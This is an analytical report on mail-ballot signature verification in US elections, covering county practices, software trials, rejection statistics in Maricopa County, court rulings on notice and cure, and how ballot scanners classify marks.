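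Cann and colleagues noted that the state had not decided what staff should do when the audit reveals an error. They could correct only that envelope or recheck the whole batch. The 1 percent sampling rate is a reason for a wider check, because each error in the sample represents about 100 errors on average, and correcting only that one leaves the rest uncorrected.

In the early stages of review, many Utah counties follow the rule "When in doubt, kick it out", meaning they refer a doubtful signature for a closer look. Cann and colleagues approved of this rule because the office can still contact the voter. Clerks choose the threshold on their signature machines, and Cann and colleagues also advised counties to use strict settings.

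This advice depends on voters' replies, and clerks estimated that only 40 to 60 percent of voters responded to a cure letter. Clerks also said that relatives often signed illegally for young people away in the military or on church missions, so some of the voters who did not respond could not truthfully have confirmed the signature. A voter who does not reply may have lost a genuine vote or may have avoided admitting that someone else signed, and Utah's response rate does not distinguish between these cases.

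### North Carolina's ten-county trial

A 2023 North Carolina law required a trial of signature verification software in ten counties, using absentee ballots from the 2024 primary. The results had no effect on the count. The state already required absentee voters to have two witnesses or a notary and to provide a copy of photo identification. Officials chose the counties at random in a way that balanced population, racial diversity and region, according to the National Association of Counties' *Ten counties to test signature verification for vote-by-mail in North Carolina primary*.

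In *Numbered Memo 2024-04*, Brinson Bell (2024), director of the State Board of Elections, set out the procedure. The State Board chose one software threshold for all ten counties. If the software accepted a signature, nobody reviewed it further. Otherwise, the county board compared it with every signature on file and voted in an open meeting. Members had to presume that the signature was genuine unless they found beyond a reasonable doubt that it differed from all those on file in "multiple, significant, and obvious respects", with no reasonable explanation.

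The results, as Carolina Public Press reported them, were as follows.

| | Ballots |
|---|---|
| Checked by software | 2,235 |
| Not matched by software | 239 |
| Also failed the manual review | 6 |

People cleared 233 (97.5 percent) of the 239 signatures that the software had not matched. If those 233 were genuine, the software had failed to match about one genuine signature in ten. The boards' very lenient standard also contributed to the high clearance rate. The procedure did not include asking the six remaining voters whether they had signed.

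Nobody reviewed the 1,996 signatures that the software accepted, so the trial could not measure false acceptances. Reviewing them would have helped only a little. If 0.225 percent of envelopes carried someone else's signature, as Street assumed for Ohio, the whole trial would have contained about five such envelopes. A useful test of false acceptances would have required many more ballots, or false signatures added by the testers.

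The trial showed more clearly where the software had trouble. Some voters had written outside a small signature box. Many reference signatures came from electronic pads at driver's licence offices, and Brinson Bell warned that these images could look pixelated or lack part of the signature. In Rowan County, the software failed to match 24 of 308 signatures, and those voters had an average age of 67. The county's election director said that many of those signatures were "just shakier or more sideways". Without the average age of all 308 voters, these figures don't establish that the software failed more often for older people, who may have cast most of the county's mail ballots.

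WUNC (2024) reported that three weeks before the results were due, state officials were still looking for an equipment vendor that could work quickly enough. The scanners arrived in June 2024 and then had trouble reading the barcodes on some envelopes. The trial cost over $450,000, or about $200 per ballot, though most of the money paid for equipment that counties could reuse. Durham County, the largest of the ten, spent 80 staff hours on the trial. Jay DeLancy, who leads the Voter Integrity Project and had urged lawmakers to adopt signature software in 2018, changed his mind after reading the results.

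### How many signatures software accepts

The software in North Carolina accepted 89 percent of signatures. Acceptance rates elsewhere were far lower in 2020. That year, Dave and Sullivan (2020) surveyed election offices for Reuters in *Bleary-eyed U.S. election officials turn to signature-verifying software* and found at least 29 counties in eight states using Parascript's software. The table also includes North Carolina's result and the 2020 figure for Clark County, Nevada, which comes from the lawsuits over the county's Agilis machine.

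| Place | Year | Signatures accepted by software |
|---|---|---|
| Denver, Colorado | 2020 | about 20% |
| Clark County, Nevada | 2020 | about 30% |
| Douglas County, Colorado | 2020 | about 40% |
| Larimer County, Colorado | 2020 | about 50% |
| Ten North Carolina counties | 2024 | 89% |

The three Colorado counties used the same company's software, but each could set its own threshold. Denver's elections director said other counties used the software too permissively and risked counting illegitimate votes, while Larimer's clerk said the workload made automation necessary. Parascript attributed the differences to turnout, envelope design, scanners and the signatures on file. Two changes over time support part of that explanation. The acceptance rate in Adams County, Colorado, jumped after officials printed a box around the signature space, which made the images more readable. Larimer's rate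 fell as fuzzy signatures from driver's licence offices became a larger share of its records.

A high acceptance rate saves work but does not measure accuracy. Dave and Sullivan reported that a worker could check two or three signatures a minute. At that speed, an office with 100,000 envelopes would need about 530 hours to review the 80 percent that Denver's software referred, and about 330 hours at Larimer's lower referral rate. Larimer's extra acceptances might nearly all have been genuine, but the office would know only if someone checked them.

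In 2020, counties differed in how they reviewed signatures that software had accepted. Colorado law required staff to review at least 2 percent. Two California counties reviewed all of them, which gave up most of the time the software had saved. Multnomah County, Oregon, reviewed all of them at first and later only a few a day. Pierce County, Washington, reviewed at least 3 percent, as well as those the software had accepted with the least confidence.

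Checking signatures that scored just above the threshold, as Pierce County does, should find more errors than checking the same number at random, because a false signature that passes is more likely to have scored near the threshold than far above it. The county still needs a random sample to estimate its overall error rate, and that sample might also reveal an imitation that scored high.

The deputy in charge of elections in Douglas County said the software had never failed an audit in five elections. The only error any official could name came from Oregon, where the software had accepted the word "deceased" as the signature of a voter named Denise. A person would probably have caught this by reading the word. The lack of other examples is weak evidence of accuracy, because staff checked only a few percent of the accepted signatures and did not contact the voters.

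No county in the Reuters survey had examined whether the software treated racial or other groups differently.

### Evidence for claims of accuracy

Parascript advertises "the industry's highest level of accuracy". VentureBeat noted in 2020 that vendors did not have to publish their error rates. Federal guidance advised offices to let software accept only nearly perfect matches and to have people check a sample, but it did not specify an acceptable error rate or a sample size.

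VentureBeat cited laboratory results from two studies, but neither tested a county's software on that county's own envelopes and reference signatures. A study from Taiwan reported that a research program was between 94.37 and 99.96 percent accurate. The other study reported results from 74.3 to 96.7 percent, depending on the data. It measured identification, which usually means picking the writer out of a group, whereas election software has to decide whether a signature belongs to one named voter.

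VentureBeat also cited a 2020 Stanford study of California. By VentureBeat's summary, signature software raised the rejection rate by 1.7 percentage points, or 74 percent, in counties that lacked human review, which implies an increase from about 2.3 to 4.0 percent. The existence of such counties is hard to reconcile with the survey in which no California county rejected a signature on the software's decision alone. Perhaps "human review" had a narrower meaning, such as a second check by another person. The counties with software may also have differed from the others in size, staffing or strictness, so the comparison does not show that the software caused the increase.

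The Washington Administrative Code's *Examination of signature verification system* requires the secretary of state to approve a system before any county in the state buys or uses it. The system must have adjustable confidence levels, including a setting at which it does not accept any signature that a trained election worker should not accept. Because this requirement concerns only false acceptances, a system that referred every envelope to staff would meet it. The requirement also uses a trained worker's judgment as the standard, so a system could pass while accepting imitations good enough to fool that worker.

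The Washington Administrative Code's *Signature verification system acceptance testing* requires a county to run its own tests before a purchase becomes final, to confirm that the software is the approved version and works as it did when the state approved it. These tests guard against a faulty installation or an unapproved update, but they do not measure how often the approved version misjudges the signatures of that county's voters.

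### Newer signatures and other proof of identity

Some Washington counties have tried to prevent challenges rather than improve how they judge signatures. Cascade PBS's *Pierce County auditor asks young voters to update their signatures* (2025) reported that the county had challenged 2,029 ballots for mismatched signatures in the November 2024 election. The county auditor, Linda Farmer, said that many voters' signatures at 18 looked totally different from the ones they gave for a driver's licence at 16. The number of challenges does not measure how well the county's software worked, because staff would already have cleared many of the signatures it referred to them.

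In an April 2025 special election, King County tested an alternative to signatures under a 2024 state law that allowed counties to run such tests. According to King County Elections' *April 2025 Alternative Verification Pilot Report*, the county applied because officials challenged some groups of voters more often than others and because signing was a barrier for some disabled people. Voters could instead confirm their identity online beforehand with a state identification number or the last four digits of their Social Security number. U.S. Digital Response, a non-profit that helped with the design, reported that voters used this option for 2.67 percent of the ballots counted.

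Low take-up in a first trial is not surprising, but it limits how much the option can help. Voters have to know about it before they vote, and those with the most to gain may not know that their signatures will fail. An office could write to voters directly, starting with those whose signatures it had challenged before. The state auditor found that rejections tend to recur, which suggests that such letters would reach many of the voters with the most to gain.

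### Maricopa County under two recorders

Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix, has changed its signature review more than once in a few years. The county recorder, an elected official, runs the review. Stephen Richer was recorder until January 2025, when Justin Heap took over after defeating him in the Republican primary. Heap had campaigned on election integrity and criticised how the county ran its elections.

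Heap described both systems in Votebeat's *Arizona's Maricopa County reports higher rate of ballot rejections for mismatched signatures*, a report on the November 2025 election. Under Richer, he said, one person reviewed a batch of 250 to 500 ballots, rechecked the work and sent doubtful signatures to a supervisor. Under Heap, two people from different parties looked at each signature at the same time. A supervisor then decided whether a doubtful one needed a third level of review.

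By 2026 the second level was also a bipartisan pair, Heap told ABC15, a Phoenix television station. The system sent every signature digitally to two people from different parties, and if either doubted it, the signature went to a second pair. Heap said that a rejection meant four people had "agreed that it's not consistent with what we have on file", but under the procedure he described, one of the first two reviewers may have thought it matched, since only one of them had to doubt it.

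Adding reviewers can make a system stricter or more lenient, depending on how it combines their decisions. Suppose each reviewer independently doubts 3 percent of genuine signatures. One reviewer would refer 3 percent, but a pair would refer almost 6 percent if either member can refer a signature. If a second pair then reviews the referrals and can reject a signature only when both members agree, many of those genuine signatures will pass. If one member's doubt is enough to reject a signature, few of the extra referrals will be cleared. Heap's account does not make clear which rule the second pair follows.

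Software scores do not appear to have decided any rejections. Under Richer, the Verus Pro software sorted signatures into two queues by score, but county officials said a person reviewed every ballot in both. Under Heap, two people review every signature. He credited "improved technology" with making comparisons faster, but neither Votebeat nor ABC15 mentioned a match score in describing his process. A score could still influence a reviewer who saw it, and the published descriptions do not make clear whether reviewers see one.

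### More rejections in Maricopa County

The number of ballots that Maricopa rejected for mismatched signatures was already rising before Heap took office.

| November election | Recorder | Mismatch rejections | Per 100,000 ballots cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Richer | about 1,800 | |
| 2024 | Richer | 7,220 | 396 |
| 2025 | Heap | 5,903 | 838 |
| 2026 | Heap | 6,089 (reported) | |

Votebeat and the Arizona Center for Investigative Reporting examined the first part of this increase in a 2024 investigation. They found that rejections for questionable signatures had tripled between the 2020 and 2022 general elections, after Richer made the review stricter in response to false fraud claims and pressure from his own party. Younger voters, newly registered voters and those without a party were disproportionately at risk of losing their votes. The county also tended to flag signatures from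 voters with disabilities and people whose signatures had changed with age.

These groups resemble those in Washington and Florida, which suggests that sparse or outdated signature records matter in Arizona too. The figures for voters without a party are harder to interpret. If these voters are younger or have registered more recently than party members, their age or lack of reference signatures could explain the difference.

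The later figures look very different depending on the starting year. *Despite smooth midterms, Valley election leaders still can't get along* (Buchanan, 2026) reports that Supervisor Tom Galvin, a Republican member of the county's governing board, complained in November 2026 that the rejection rate had more than tripled since 2022. The reported counts are consistent with that, but the number of rejections had already quadrupled between 2022 and 2024, under Richer, and was lower in 2026 than in 2024. Because fewer people usually vote in midterms, the rate could still have risen from 2024 to 2026. It would match the 2024 rate if voters cast about 1.54 million ballots in 2026 and exceed it if they cast fewer.

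The rate more than doubled from 2024 to 2025, but the two elections differed in ways that could raise it even if reviewers applied the same standard. The 2025 election consisted of local contests and a vote on a health-district tax, and the county sent ballots to all 2.7 million registered voters. Heap's office suggested that this brought out people who had not voted by mail for years and had only one signature on file. Voters also had less time to cure a signature, because Arizona allows five days after a federal election but only three after a local one.

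Beck (2026) compared 2026 with 2022 for ABC15 in *Why more Maricopa County mail ballots were rejected compared to 2022*. That comparison avoids some of these problems because both elections were midterms with a race for governor. But by 2026 some voters who returned a mail ballot in person could show identification and skip the signature check, so the office was no longer checking signatures from the same mix of voters.

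### Heap's defence and the supervisors' criticism

Heap argues that bipartisan review is faster, more secure and inspires more trust. He said his staff checked the mail ballots handed in on Election Day 2025 in 8.5 hours, compared with 48 hours in the 2024 primary, but a deputy county elections director said the 2024 check had taken one day. In 2026, Heap presented the higher rejection rate as a sign that the process had worked properly.

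Supervisors from his own party disagree. Galvin asked Heap whether rejecting more signatures increased trust, and warned that losing candidates might sue to have the ballots counted. Kelety (2026) reported in *Arizona midterms begin with spotlight on largest county's controversial election system* that Galvin feared a "looming disaster" in which valid ballots failed for "arbitrary reasons". Supervisor Kate Brophy McGee asked where in the county the rejected ballots came from, which could help reveal a local fault. The recorder and the board also fought in court over control of elections until they settled in 2026. Wirtz (2026) reported in *Maricopa County board and recorder clash over election canvass meeting* that Heap skipped the board's meeting that November to certify the results and presented his early-ballot data at a separate press conference.

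One person's signatures vary, and the Washington auditors found that even experienced reviewers could reach different conclusions about a match. Heap, however, told the board, "In the end, signatures either match or they don't." He has also said that the county's rejection rate is within the national average. In 2024 the national rate for non-matching or incomplete signatures was roughly 500 per 100,000 returned ballots. Maricopa's rate was below that in 2024 and well above it in November 2025.

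A higher rejection rate could support either side. If 838 signatures were rejected per 100,000 ballots, 800 could be genuine and 38 false, which would justify the supervisors' alarm. Alternatively, 400 could be genuine and 438 false, which would mean that the new review had caught hundreds of false signatures.

The size of the increase makes it unlikely that all the additional rejections were false signatures that Richer's staff would have missed, as a strong version of Heap's defence would claim. The county rejected 442 more signatures per 100,000 ballots in 2025 than in 2024. If people other than the voter had signed 225 envelopes per 100,000, the rate Street assumed for Ohio, and Richer's staff had missed all of them while Heap's staff caught them all, 217 of the additional rejections, nearly half, would still be genuine signatures. False signatures could explain the whole increase only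 if they were about twice as common as Street assumed. That is possible, especially if an all-mail election led more relatives to sign for each other, but it would need evidence.

The county could obtain that evidence because rejected ballots stay in envelopes that identify the voters. An independent team could contact 400 of these voters at random and ask who signed their envelopes. If all 400 answered truthfully, the team could estimate the share of genuine signatures to within about five percentage points. Some voters would not reply. Others would hesitate to admit that a relative had signed, so the team would have to promise not to use voters' answers against them.

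A second test could separate the effect of the review procedure from the effect of the change in voters. The office could give copies of the same 2025 envelopes to two groups of reviewers, one using Richer's procedure and the other using Heap's, without telling either group the original decisions. If the reviewers using Heap's procedure rejected many more envelopes, the procedure probably caused at least part of the increase. If both groups rejected similar numbers, the more likely causes would be who voted, which signatures the county had on file and how long voters had to respond.

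## What courts have decided about signature matching

Courts have heard two opposite complaints about signature matching. Voters whose ballots were rejected say officials discard genuine ballots without asking the voters whether they signed. Losing candidates and their parties say officials accept signatures they should reject. In both, judges mostly decide whether the procedure was lawful. They seldom decide who signed a particular envelope.

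### How the legal tests treat errors

Federal courts have used two tests. The due process test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about disability benefits. A judge considers how much a person stands to lose, how likely the current procedure is to cause that loss by mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help. The judge weighs these against the government's interests, including the cost of the safeguard.

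Under the other test, called Anderson-Burdick after Supreme Court cases of 1983 and 1992, courts first consider how much an election rule burdens voters. If the burden is severe, the state must show that it drew the rule narrowly to serve a compelling interest. If the burden is light, an ordinary regulatory interest is usually enough.

Neither the due process test nor Anderson-Burdick sets a maximum error rate. Suppose an office without a cure process wrongly rejects 5,000 of a million ballots, and a timely letter would let half of those voters have their votes counted. Under the due process test, a judge would weigh those 2,500 votes against the cost of sending the letters. Under Anderson-Burdick, much depends on whether the judge measures the burden as a 0.5 percent risk of losing a vote, averaged over all voters, or as the complete loss of a vote for each of the 5,000.

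### Rulings that required notice and a chance to cure

In New Hampshire, locally elected moderators compared the signature on an absentee envelope with the one on the voter's ballot application. Their decision was final, and nobody notified the voter. Three voters whose ballots were rejected in 2016 challenged this procedure in federal district court in New Hampshire, in *Saucedo v. Gardner* (2018). Judge Landya McCafferty applied the due process test and barred the state from enforcing the signature requirement.

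Moderators had rejected 275 of 78,430 absentee ballots (0.35 percent) for mismatch in that election. The state argued that this made the risk of error extremely slight. McCafferty agreed that the rate was low, but she noted that it still meant hundreds of lost votes over several elections and that 17 votes had decided a state senate race in 2016. A rejected voter also had no way to get the vote back.

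The state's figure measures rejections as a share of all ballots. Moderators therefore wrongly rejected no more than about 0.35 percent of genuine signatures, but the figure would be the same whether 10 or 270 of the 275 rejections were mistakes.

Linton Mohammed, a forensic document examiner who testified for the voters, said that an examiner normally needs at least ten known signatures for comparison, but New Hampshire's moderators had only one. He also said that laypeople are more likely to reject a genuine signature than to accept a false one. The state did not dispute his opinions. The 2001 experiment by Kam and colleagues found the same pattern, but the moderators rejected genuine signatures far less often than the laypeople in the experiment did. At the laypeople's rate, they would have rejected about 20,000 ballots. The moderators rejected so few ballots that if they accepted even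 1 percent of false signatures, their false acceptance rate was higher than their false rejection rate. They could still have wrongly rejected more ballots than they wrongly accepted, because false signatures are so rare.

The state's manual told moderators to reject a ballot only if it was more likely than not that different people had signed the two forms. One moderator rejected only "drastically different" signatures, while another was sometimes satisfied if one or two letters shared a style. Taken literally, the manual's standard allows very few rejections. If 0.225 percent of envelopes carry a false signature, as Street assumed for Ohio, a discrepancy would have to be about 443 times as common in false signatures as in genuine ones before the signature was more likely false than genuine. An untrained moderator with one reference signature could hardly judge whether a discrepancy was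 that strong a sign of a false signature.

Rejection rates for signature mismatch varied sharply among the 318 polling places. No ballots were rejected for mismatch at 236 of them, while one ward in Portsmouth rejected 5.21 percent and another rejected 0.43 percent. The state said that other variables could explain such differences. Chance is unlikely to explain the 5.21 percent rate, which requires at least five rejections. If every moderator had rejected ballots at the statewide rate, there would be less than a 1 percent chance that any polling place would have at least five rejections and a rate that high. The ward's voters may still have differed from those elsewhere.

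McCafferty considered a phone call or similar step an easy remedy because the application form already had spaces for a phone number and email address. The 82 polling places with any mismatches averaged between three and four each. Moderators already used outside evidence, though haphazardly. One allowed more variation in signatures from assisted living facilities, while another rejected a ballot partly because an assistant had seen the voter's signature on medical documents.

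The state objected that a moderator could not verify a voter's identity by telephone. McCafferty replied that the signature check did not verify identity either, because it compared the signature on the envelope only with the one on the application. An impostor who had signed both could have passed. The state cited two cases of absentee fraud, but signature matching had not uncovered either of them. The plaintiffs estimated that about 740 people had lost their votes because of signature matching in three general elections.

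Two months later, federal Judge May (2018) also ordered further safeguards in the Georgia case *Martin v. Kemp*. Georgia officials compared signatures twice, first on the ballot application and then on the envelope. State law gave people a hearing and an appeal if officials questioned their eligibility to vote, but not if officials questioned their handwriting. The order covered applications and ballots rejected in that election solely for a signature mismatch. Officials had to give voters whose applications were rejected a provisional ballot and an explanation of how they would review it.

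The Georgia plaintiffs emphasised Gwinnett County, where they said officials had rejected 9.6 percent of mail ballots, compared with 1.9 percent in neighbouring DeKalb County. Mismatched signatures explained little of that difference, accounting for only nine of the 524 ballots Gwinnett had rejected by 18 October. The county had also rejected 185 ballot applications for mismatched signatures, so most of the people affected had not yet received a ballot and could still apply again or vote in person. Georgia later gave voters until the end of the provisional ballot period to cure a mismatch, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Martin v. Kemp* (2024). The state now checks identification numbers instead of handwriting.

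Florida already let voters cure a signature mismatch in 2018, but the deadline was 5 p.m. on the day before the election. Some people who returned their ballots on time learned of a mismatch only after that deadline. People who cast provisional ballots, which officials count only after confirming eligibility, could not cure a mismatch at all. The Democratic Party and Senator Bill Nelson's campaign asked a federal court to count every ballot rejected for mismatch. The court instead gave voters who were notified too late until 5 p.m. on 17 November to confirm their identity, as recorded in Justia's *Democratic Executive Committee of Florida et al v. Detzner* (2018).

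A federal appeals court refused to suspend that order. In *Democratic Executive Committee of Florida v. Laurel M. Lee*, Judge Rosenbaum (2019) applied the Anderson-Burdick test and identified two sources of error. Florida had no uniform standards or required training, so counties reviewed signatures differently. Even expert reviewers would reject some genuine ballots, because the pen, the writing surface and the voter's health all affect a signature. Training can reduce only avoidable errors, but letting voters cure rejected ballots also helps those whose signatures really do look different.

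Judge Tjoflat wrote a 42-page dissent. According to Orlando Weekly, he objected that the extra time to cure was inconsistent with what the Democrats had requested. The majority ruled only on an emergency request by the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which had to show that its appeal was likely to succeed, so the ruling did not settle whether Florida's law was constitutional.

### The contrary ruling on Texas

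In September 2020, a federal district judge ordered the Texas secretary of state to instruct local officials either to stop rejecting ballots for mismatched signatures or to give voters timely notice and a chance to respond. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, suspended the order two weeks before the election. Officials could therefore keep rejecting ballots without telling voters until after the election (The Texas Tribune, 2020).

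In *Richardson v. Hughs*, Judge Smith (2020), writing for the court, disagreed with the New Hampshire decision at almost every step. The due process clause protects life, liberty and property, and Smith found no binding precedent that made voting, let alone voting by mail, a liberty or property interest. On that view, voters have no due process claim, so a court does not consider the risk of error. Even if they had one, he wrote, judges should use Anderson-Burdick, because *Mathews* gives too little weight to the state's role in regulating elections.

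Smith then measured the burden on voters as a whole. He found signature matching less burdensome than the photo identification law that the Supreme Court upheld in *Crawford v. Marion County Election Board* in 2008, because voters did not have to obtain any documents. Measuring the burden on all voters together can hide errors that fall mainly on one group. In Washington's general elections, for example, officials rejected a small share of all ballots for mismatch but about one in 39 ballots from voters aged 18 to 25.

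The comparison with photo identification also has a weakness, because people usually know whether they have an identity card but cannot know whether a reviewer will doubt their signature. Smith answered that the Supreme Court had accepted some unpredictable risks, such as a wallet stolen on the way to the polls. But Indiana voters without identification could cast a provisional ballot and had ten days to visit an office and complete an affidavit. Smith replied that the justices had never made this option a condition of upholding the law.

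He also pointed out that Texas let a witness sign for a voter who could not, and that people worried about their signatures could vote in person. Voting in person helps only those who expect a problem and can reach a polling place. Texas had until ten days after the election to notify voters whose ballots were rejected, and by then they could no longer vote in person.

Smith cited in support *Lemons v. Bradbury*, a 2008 case in which another appeals court upheld Oregon's signature checks on referendum petitions even though signers got no individual notice. McCafferty had found that case unlike New Hampshire's because Oregon let the public object and reviewed every rejected signature more than once. Texas also had some internal review. In counties with a signature committee, rejection needed a majority vote, and a second board could overrule a rejection but not an acceptance. The voter could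 not take part in either decision.

Smith gave less weight to the evidence of fraud than McCafferty had. He held that Texas could act to prevent fraud without showing that mismatched ballots were fraudulent. Because he did not consider the burden on voters severe, he also did not require the state to show that a less burdensome procedure would fail.

The Texas ruling has limited force as precedent. Another judge described an opinion at that stage as "essentially written in sand", in a concurrence quoted in 600 Camp's *Staying the Staying?* (2020). In 2022 the Fifth Circuit threw out the district judge's order because local officials verify signatures and the voters had sued the secretary of state instead. That decision, summarised in Justia's *Flores v. Scott* (2022), did not settle whether the Constitution requires notice and cure.

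### Pennsylvania's election code

Days after the Texas ruling, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that the state's election code did not allow county boards to reject a mail ballot solely because of a signature comparison. The code required boards to check that the voter had completed the declaration on the envelope, but not to compare handwriting. Other parts of the code did require a comparison when people signed in at a polling place, which suggested that lawmakers had deliberately left it out for mail ballots. Because the ruling rested on the wording of the code rather than on error rates, the legislature could change the result by amending the code.

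### Washington's Supreme Court and the role of cure

The most detailed recent ruling came in March 2025, when the Washington Supreme Court unanimously upheld the state's signature verification law (Washington Secretary of State, *Washington Supreme Court Upholds Signature Verification Process in Vet Voice v. Hobbs*). Justice González wrote the opinion (*Vet Voice Foundation v. Hobbs*, 2025). Three organisations and four voters had asked the state's courts to end signature verification, arguing that it inevitably disqualified lawful votes, especially those of voters of color, young people, first-time voters and people who did not speak English (State Democracy Research Initiative, *Vet Voice Foundation v. Hobbs*, 2024).

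Mohammed again testified for the voters. He said that a certified examiner needs an hour to verify a simple signature and at least two to four hours for a complicated one, while election workers take about three seconds for the first look. At an hour each, the 4.2 million ballots in Washington's 2020 general election would have taken about 2,000 full-time examiners a year to verify. He concluded that reliable signature matching was incompatible with running an election.

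This time, the other side had its own handwriting experts. Mark Songer, a document examiner, said that the work of election staff was not comparable to that of forensic examiners. An examiner gives a court an expert conclusion about a signature, whereas election staff decide which ballots to send for cure. Brett Bishop, who had trained Washington's election administrators, said that laypeople could learn to judge most ballot signatures competently.

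Songer's distinction is persuasive for the first review, where a mistake can be harmless if the voter gets a letter and answers it. But if no one answers, the voter loses the vote because of the screening result, even though no one has examined the signature as carefully as Mohammed recommended. About 40 percent of challenges in Washington between 2020 and 2024 ended without a cure.

The experts on fraud, both political scientists, disagreed about what a small number of cases meant. Michael Herron found 40 potential cases in recent years, none of which involved a signature on a mail ballot envelope. Robert Stein replied that few cases could mean that signature checks were deterring fraud. The number of prosecutions is a poor measure of fraud. King County's prosecutor declined to charge any of the more than 100 people referred for suspected fraud in 2017, 2020 and 2022, whereas Pierce County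 prosecuted several people after the 2020 election, most of whom had cast the ballot of a dead spouse or other relative.

The trial judge had decided that the case needed more factual development, but the Supreme Court ruled for the state without a trial. González assumed that strict scrutiny applied, which required the state to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law. He held that the state did not have to prove by experiment or statistics that signature checks prevented fraud. He accepted as evidence sworn statements from election officials that the checks stopped invalid ballots. He also found drawbacks in the alternatives, since some voters have no identity documents and others may fear identity theft if they write a licence number on an envelope.

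The plaintiffs had brought a facial challenge, which attacks a law as written rather than its use in a particular county or case. González reasoned that the statute itself did not require workers to reject any valid ballot. The errors came from people applying it, so evidence of errors could not easily defeat the law. A facial challenge succeeded against New Hampshire's law, but voters there had no notice, review or appeal to offset the errors.

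The cure process was central to the decision, which upheld signature verification "at least when coupled with the increasingly expansive cure system". Lawmakers had recently required counties to contact voters by telephone, email and text message where possible. New rules also let voters cure a mismatch with the last four digits of a Social Security number or a driver's licence number. This especially helps voters whose handwriting varies, because a second signature might not match either.

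The opinion contains reasons to doubt that the cure process had solved the problem. Between 2016 and 2022, more than 170,000 of over 37 million ballots failed signature verification and were never cured. Two of the plaintiffs said that officials had rejected their attempts to cure. Julie Wise, King County's elections director and a defendant, once had her own signature challenged, though she cured it.

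After the hearing, the plaintiffs submitted figures showing that mismatch rejections had risen from 0.47 percent in the 2020 general election to 0.60 percent in 2024. González noted that their request did not address the cure rate. But final rejections normally exclude cured ballots, so the increase suggests that cures had not offset whatever was causing more mismatches. The figures cannot show the full effect of the reforms because some took effect only in 2025.

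González called the loss of tens of thousands of votes in every election a significant constitutional concern and said voters could still challenge how specific places applied the law. Such a case could focus on a county with an unusually high rejection rate, or on the differences in rejection rates between ethnic groups that the state auditor found.

In 2024, the Kansas Supreme Court held that the legislature could require signature matching as proof of a voter's eligibility, but it sent the case back for a decision on whether the procedure satisfied equal protection and due process. The Kansas secretary of state defended the law in a 2025 court filing.

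### Claims that officials checked too little

Kari Lake, the Republican candidate who lost Arizona's 2022 election for governor, argued in *Lake v. Hobbs* that Maricopa County had accepted signatures without properly comparing them. Her expert used computer records to show that staff had spent less than three seconds on many signatures. After a trial in May 2023, Judge Peter Thompson ruled against her. He found that Arizona law set no minimum time for comparing signatures and that a reviewer could recognise a consistent signature quickly.

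The voters in Washington and Kari Lake in Arizona both complained about three-second signature reviews, but the voters feared that genuine signatures would be rejected, while Lake feared that false ones would be accepted. Speed alone does not show which error is more common. Staff usually look again only at doubtful signatures, so a longer first review would probably help most with catching false signatures that pass at a glance. Voters whose genuine signatures fail would probably benefit more from a better cure process, which lets them confirm that they signed.

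Lake needed evidence about who had signed the envelopes. Even if staff approved a batch without looking, almost all the signatures in it could be genuine. A fast review shows that the safeguard was weak, but not how many false signatures got through or which candidate those votes helped.

### The Agilis machine in court

Three Nevada cases in 2020 concerned Clark County's Agilis machine. In *Kraus v. Cegavske*, filed before the election, the Trump campaign and Nevada Republicans objected to the machine's settings and asked a state court to stop its use. Judge James Wilson refused because he found no evidence that the county had counted, or would count, any vote that should not be counted.

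In *Stokke v. Cegavske*, filed in federal court just after the election, the plaintiffs also complained that many driver's licence signatures were below the resolution the machine's maker required. Judge Andrew Gordon declined to issue an emergency order, finding little evidence that the machine was failing to do its job. Trump's proposed electors then contested the result in *Law v. Whitmer*. Judge James Russell found that they had not proved that the machine caused the county to accept illegal votes, and Nevada's Supreme Court upheld his decision.

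The complaints about settings and image quality were technically plausible, since poor images can lower the scores of genuine signatures, and a county may respond by lowering its threshold. But proving that the machine had accepted false signatures as a result would have required testing it on signatures whose writers were known, using the county's own images and threshold.

Jill Stokke's claim that someone had used her ballot was a more direct allegation of false acceptance. If true, it would be evidence against the software only if the software, rather than a member of staff, had accepted the signature. Even then, one case would be weak evidence about the overall error rate. The plaintiffs' failure to prove that the machine was inaccurate also does not establish that it was accurate.

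### Court records as evidence of accuracy

Lawsuits have revealed many facts that election offices might not otherwise have published, such as New Hampshire's rejection rates by polling place and the different standards its moderators used. They have produced much less evidence about accuracy. The three opinions that discuss Mohammed's evidence, from New Hampshire, Florida and Washington, report no test of local reviewers on signatures whose signers were known.

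The effect of his evidence also depended on the opposing evidence. New Hampshire did not dispute his opinions, and McCafferty treated them as established. In Washington, other experts contradicted him, and the state had a cure process that González considered important. The different outcomes therefore do not imply that Washington's reviewers were more accurate than New Hampshire's.

The people who sue are also unrepresentative. A voter who learns that their ballot was rejected can tell a court that the signature was genuine, but someone whose stolen ballot was accepted may never find out. Court files therefore contain many more identifiable false rejections than false acceptances, whatever the true numbers are. Also missing from the files are voters who never hear about a rejection or don't have time for a lawsuit.

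A trial over one county's practices could fill some of these gaps, because lawyers could obtain the software scores and reviewers' decisions for a random sample of envelopes and question the voters under oath. Washington's case ended before lawyers could collect such evidence at trial.

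## How scanners flag unclear votes and how people decide them

A ballot scanner measures the amount of ink at fixed places on the paper and applies a rule to each measurement. People usually see only the ballots the scanner flags under that rule, so it can miss a vote without anyone noticing.

### From paper to pixels

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, describe two types of scanner. Older machines have a light sensor for each column of ovals. Black timing marks along the edge of the page show where each row lies, and a filled oval reflects less light than an empty one. Newer machines capture an image of the whole page, which software then processes in steps:

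1. It corrects the stretching that occurs when the paper speeds up or slows down on its way past the sensor.
2. It lines the image up with a reference ballot, using printed shapes, so that every oval is in a known position.
3. It corrects the colours.
4. It cuts out a small image of each oval.
5. It classes each oval as blank or marked.

The software then applies the rules of each contest, such as one choice for governor. If the software misaligns the page, part of a filled oval may fall outside the area it measures.

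The system that Georgia introduced in 2020 shows how the last step can work. Dominion Voting Systems supplied it, and the Georgia State Election Board (2026) now calls it "Liberty Vote (Dominion)". The software counts the dark pixels in the target area inside each oval:

fill = dark pixels in the target ÷ all pixels in the target

It then compares the result with two thresholds. A mark at or above the upper threshold is a vote, and a mark below the lower one is not. Anything in between is ambiguous, and people decide whether it is a vote. In *Curling et al v. Raffensperger et al*, Judge Totenberg (2020) recorded the default settings, which Georgia used in its June and August elections that year, and the new settings it adopted in September.

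| Scanner's result | Default settings | Georgia's settings from September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| No vote | below 12% | below 10% |
| Ambiguous mark | 12% to just under 35% | 10% to just under 20% |
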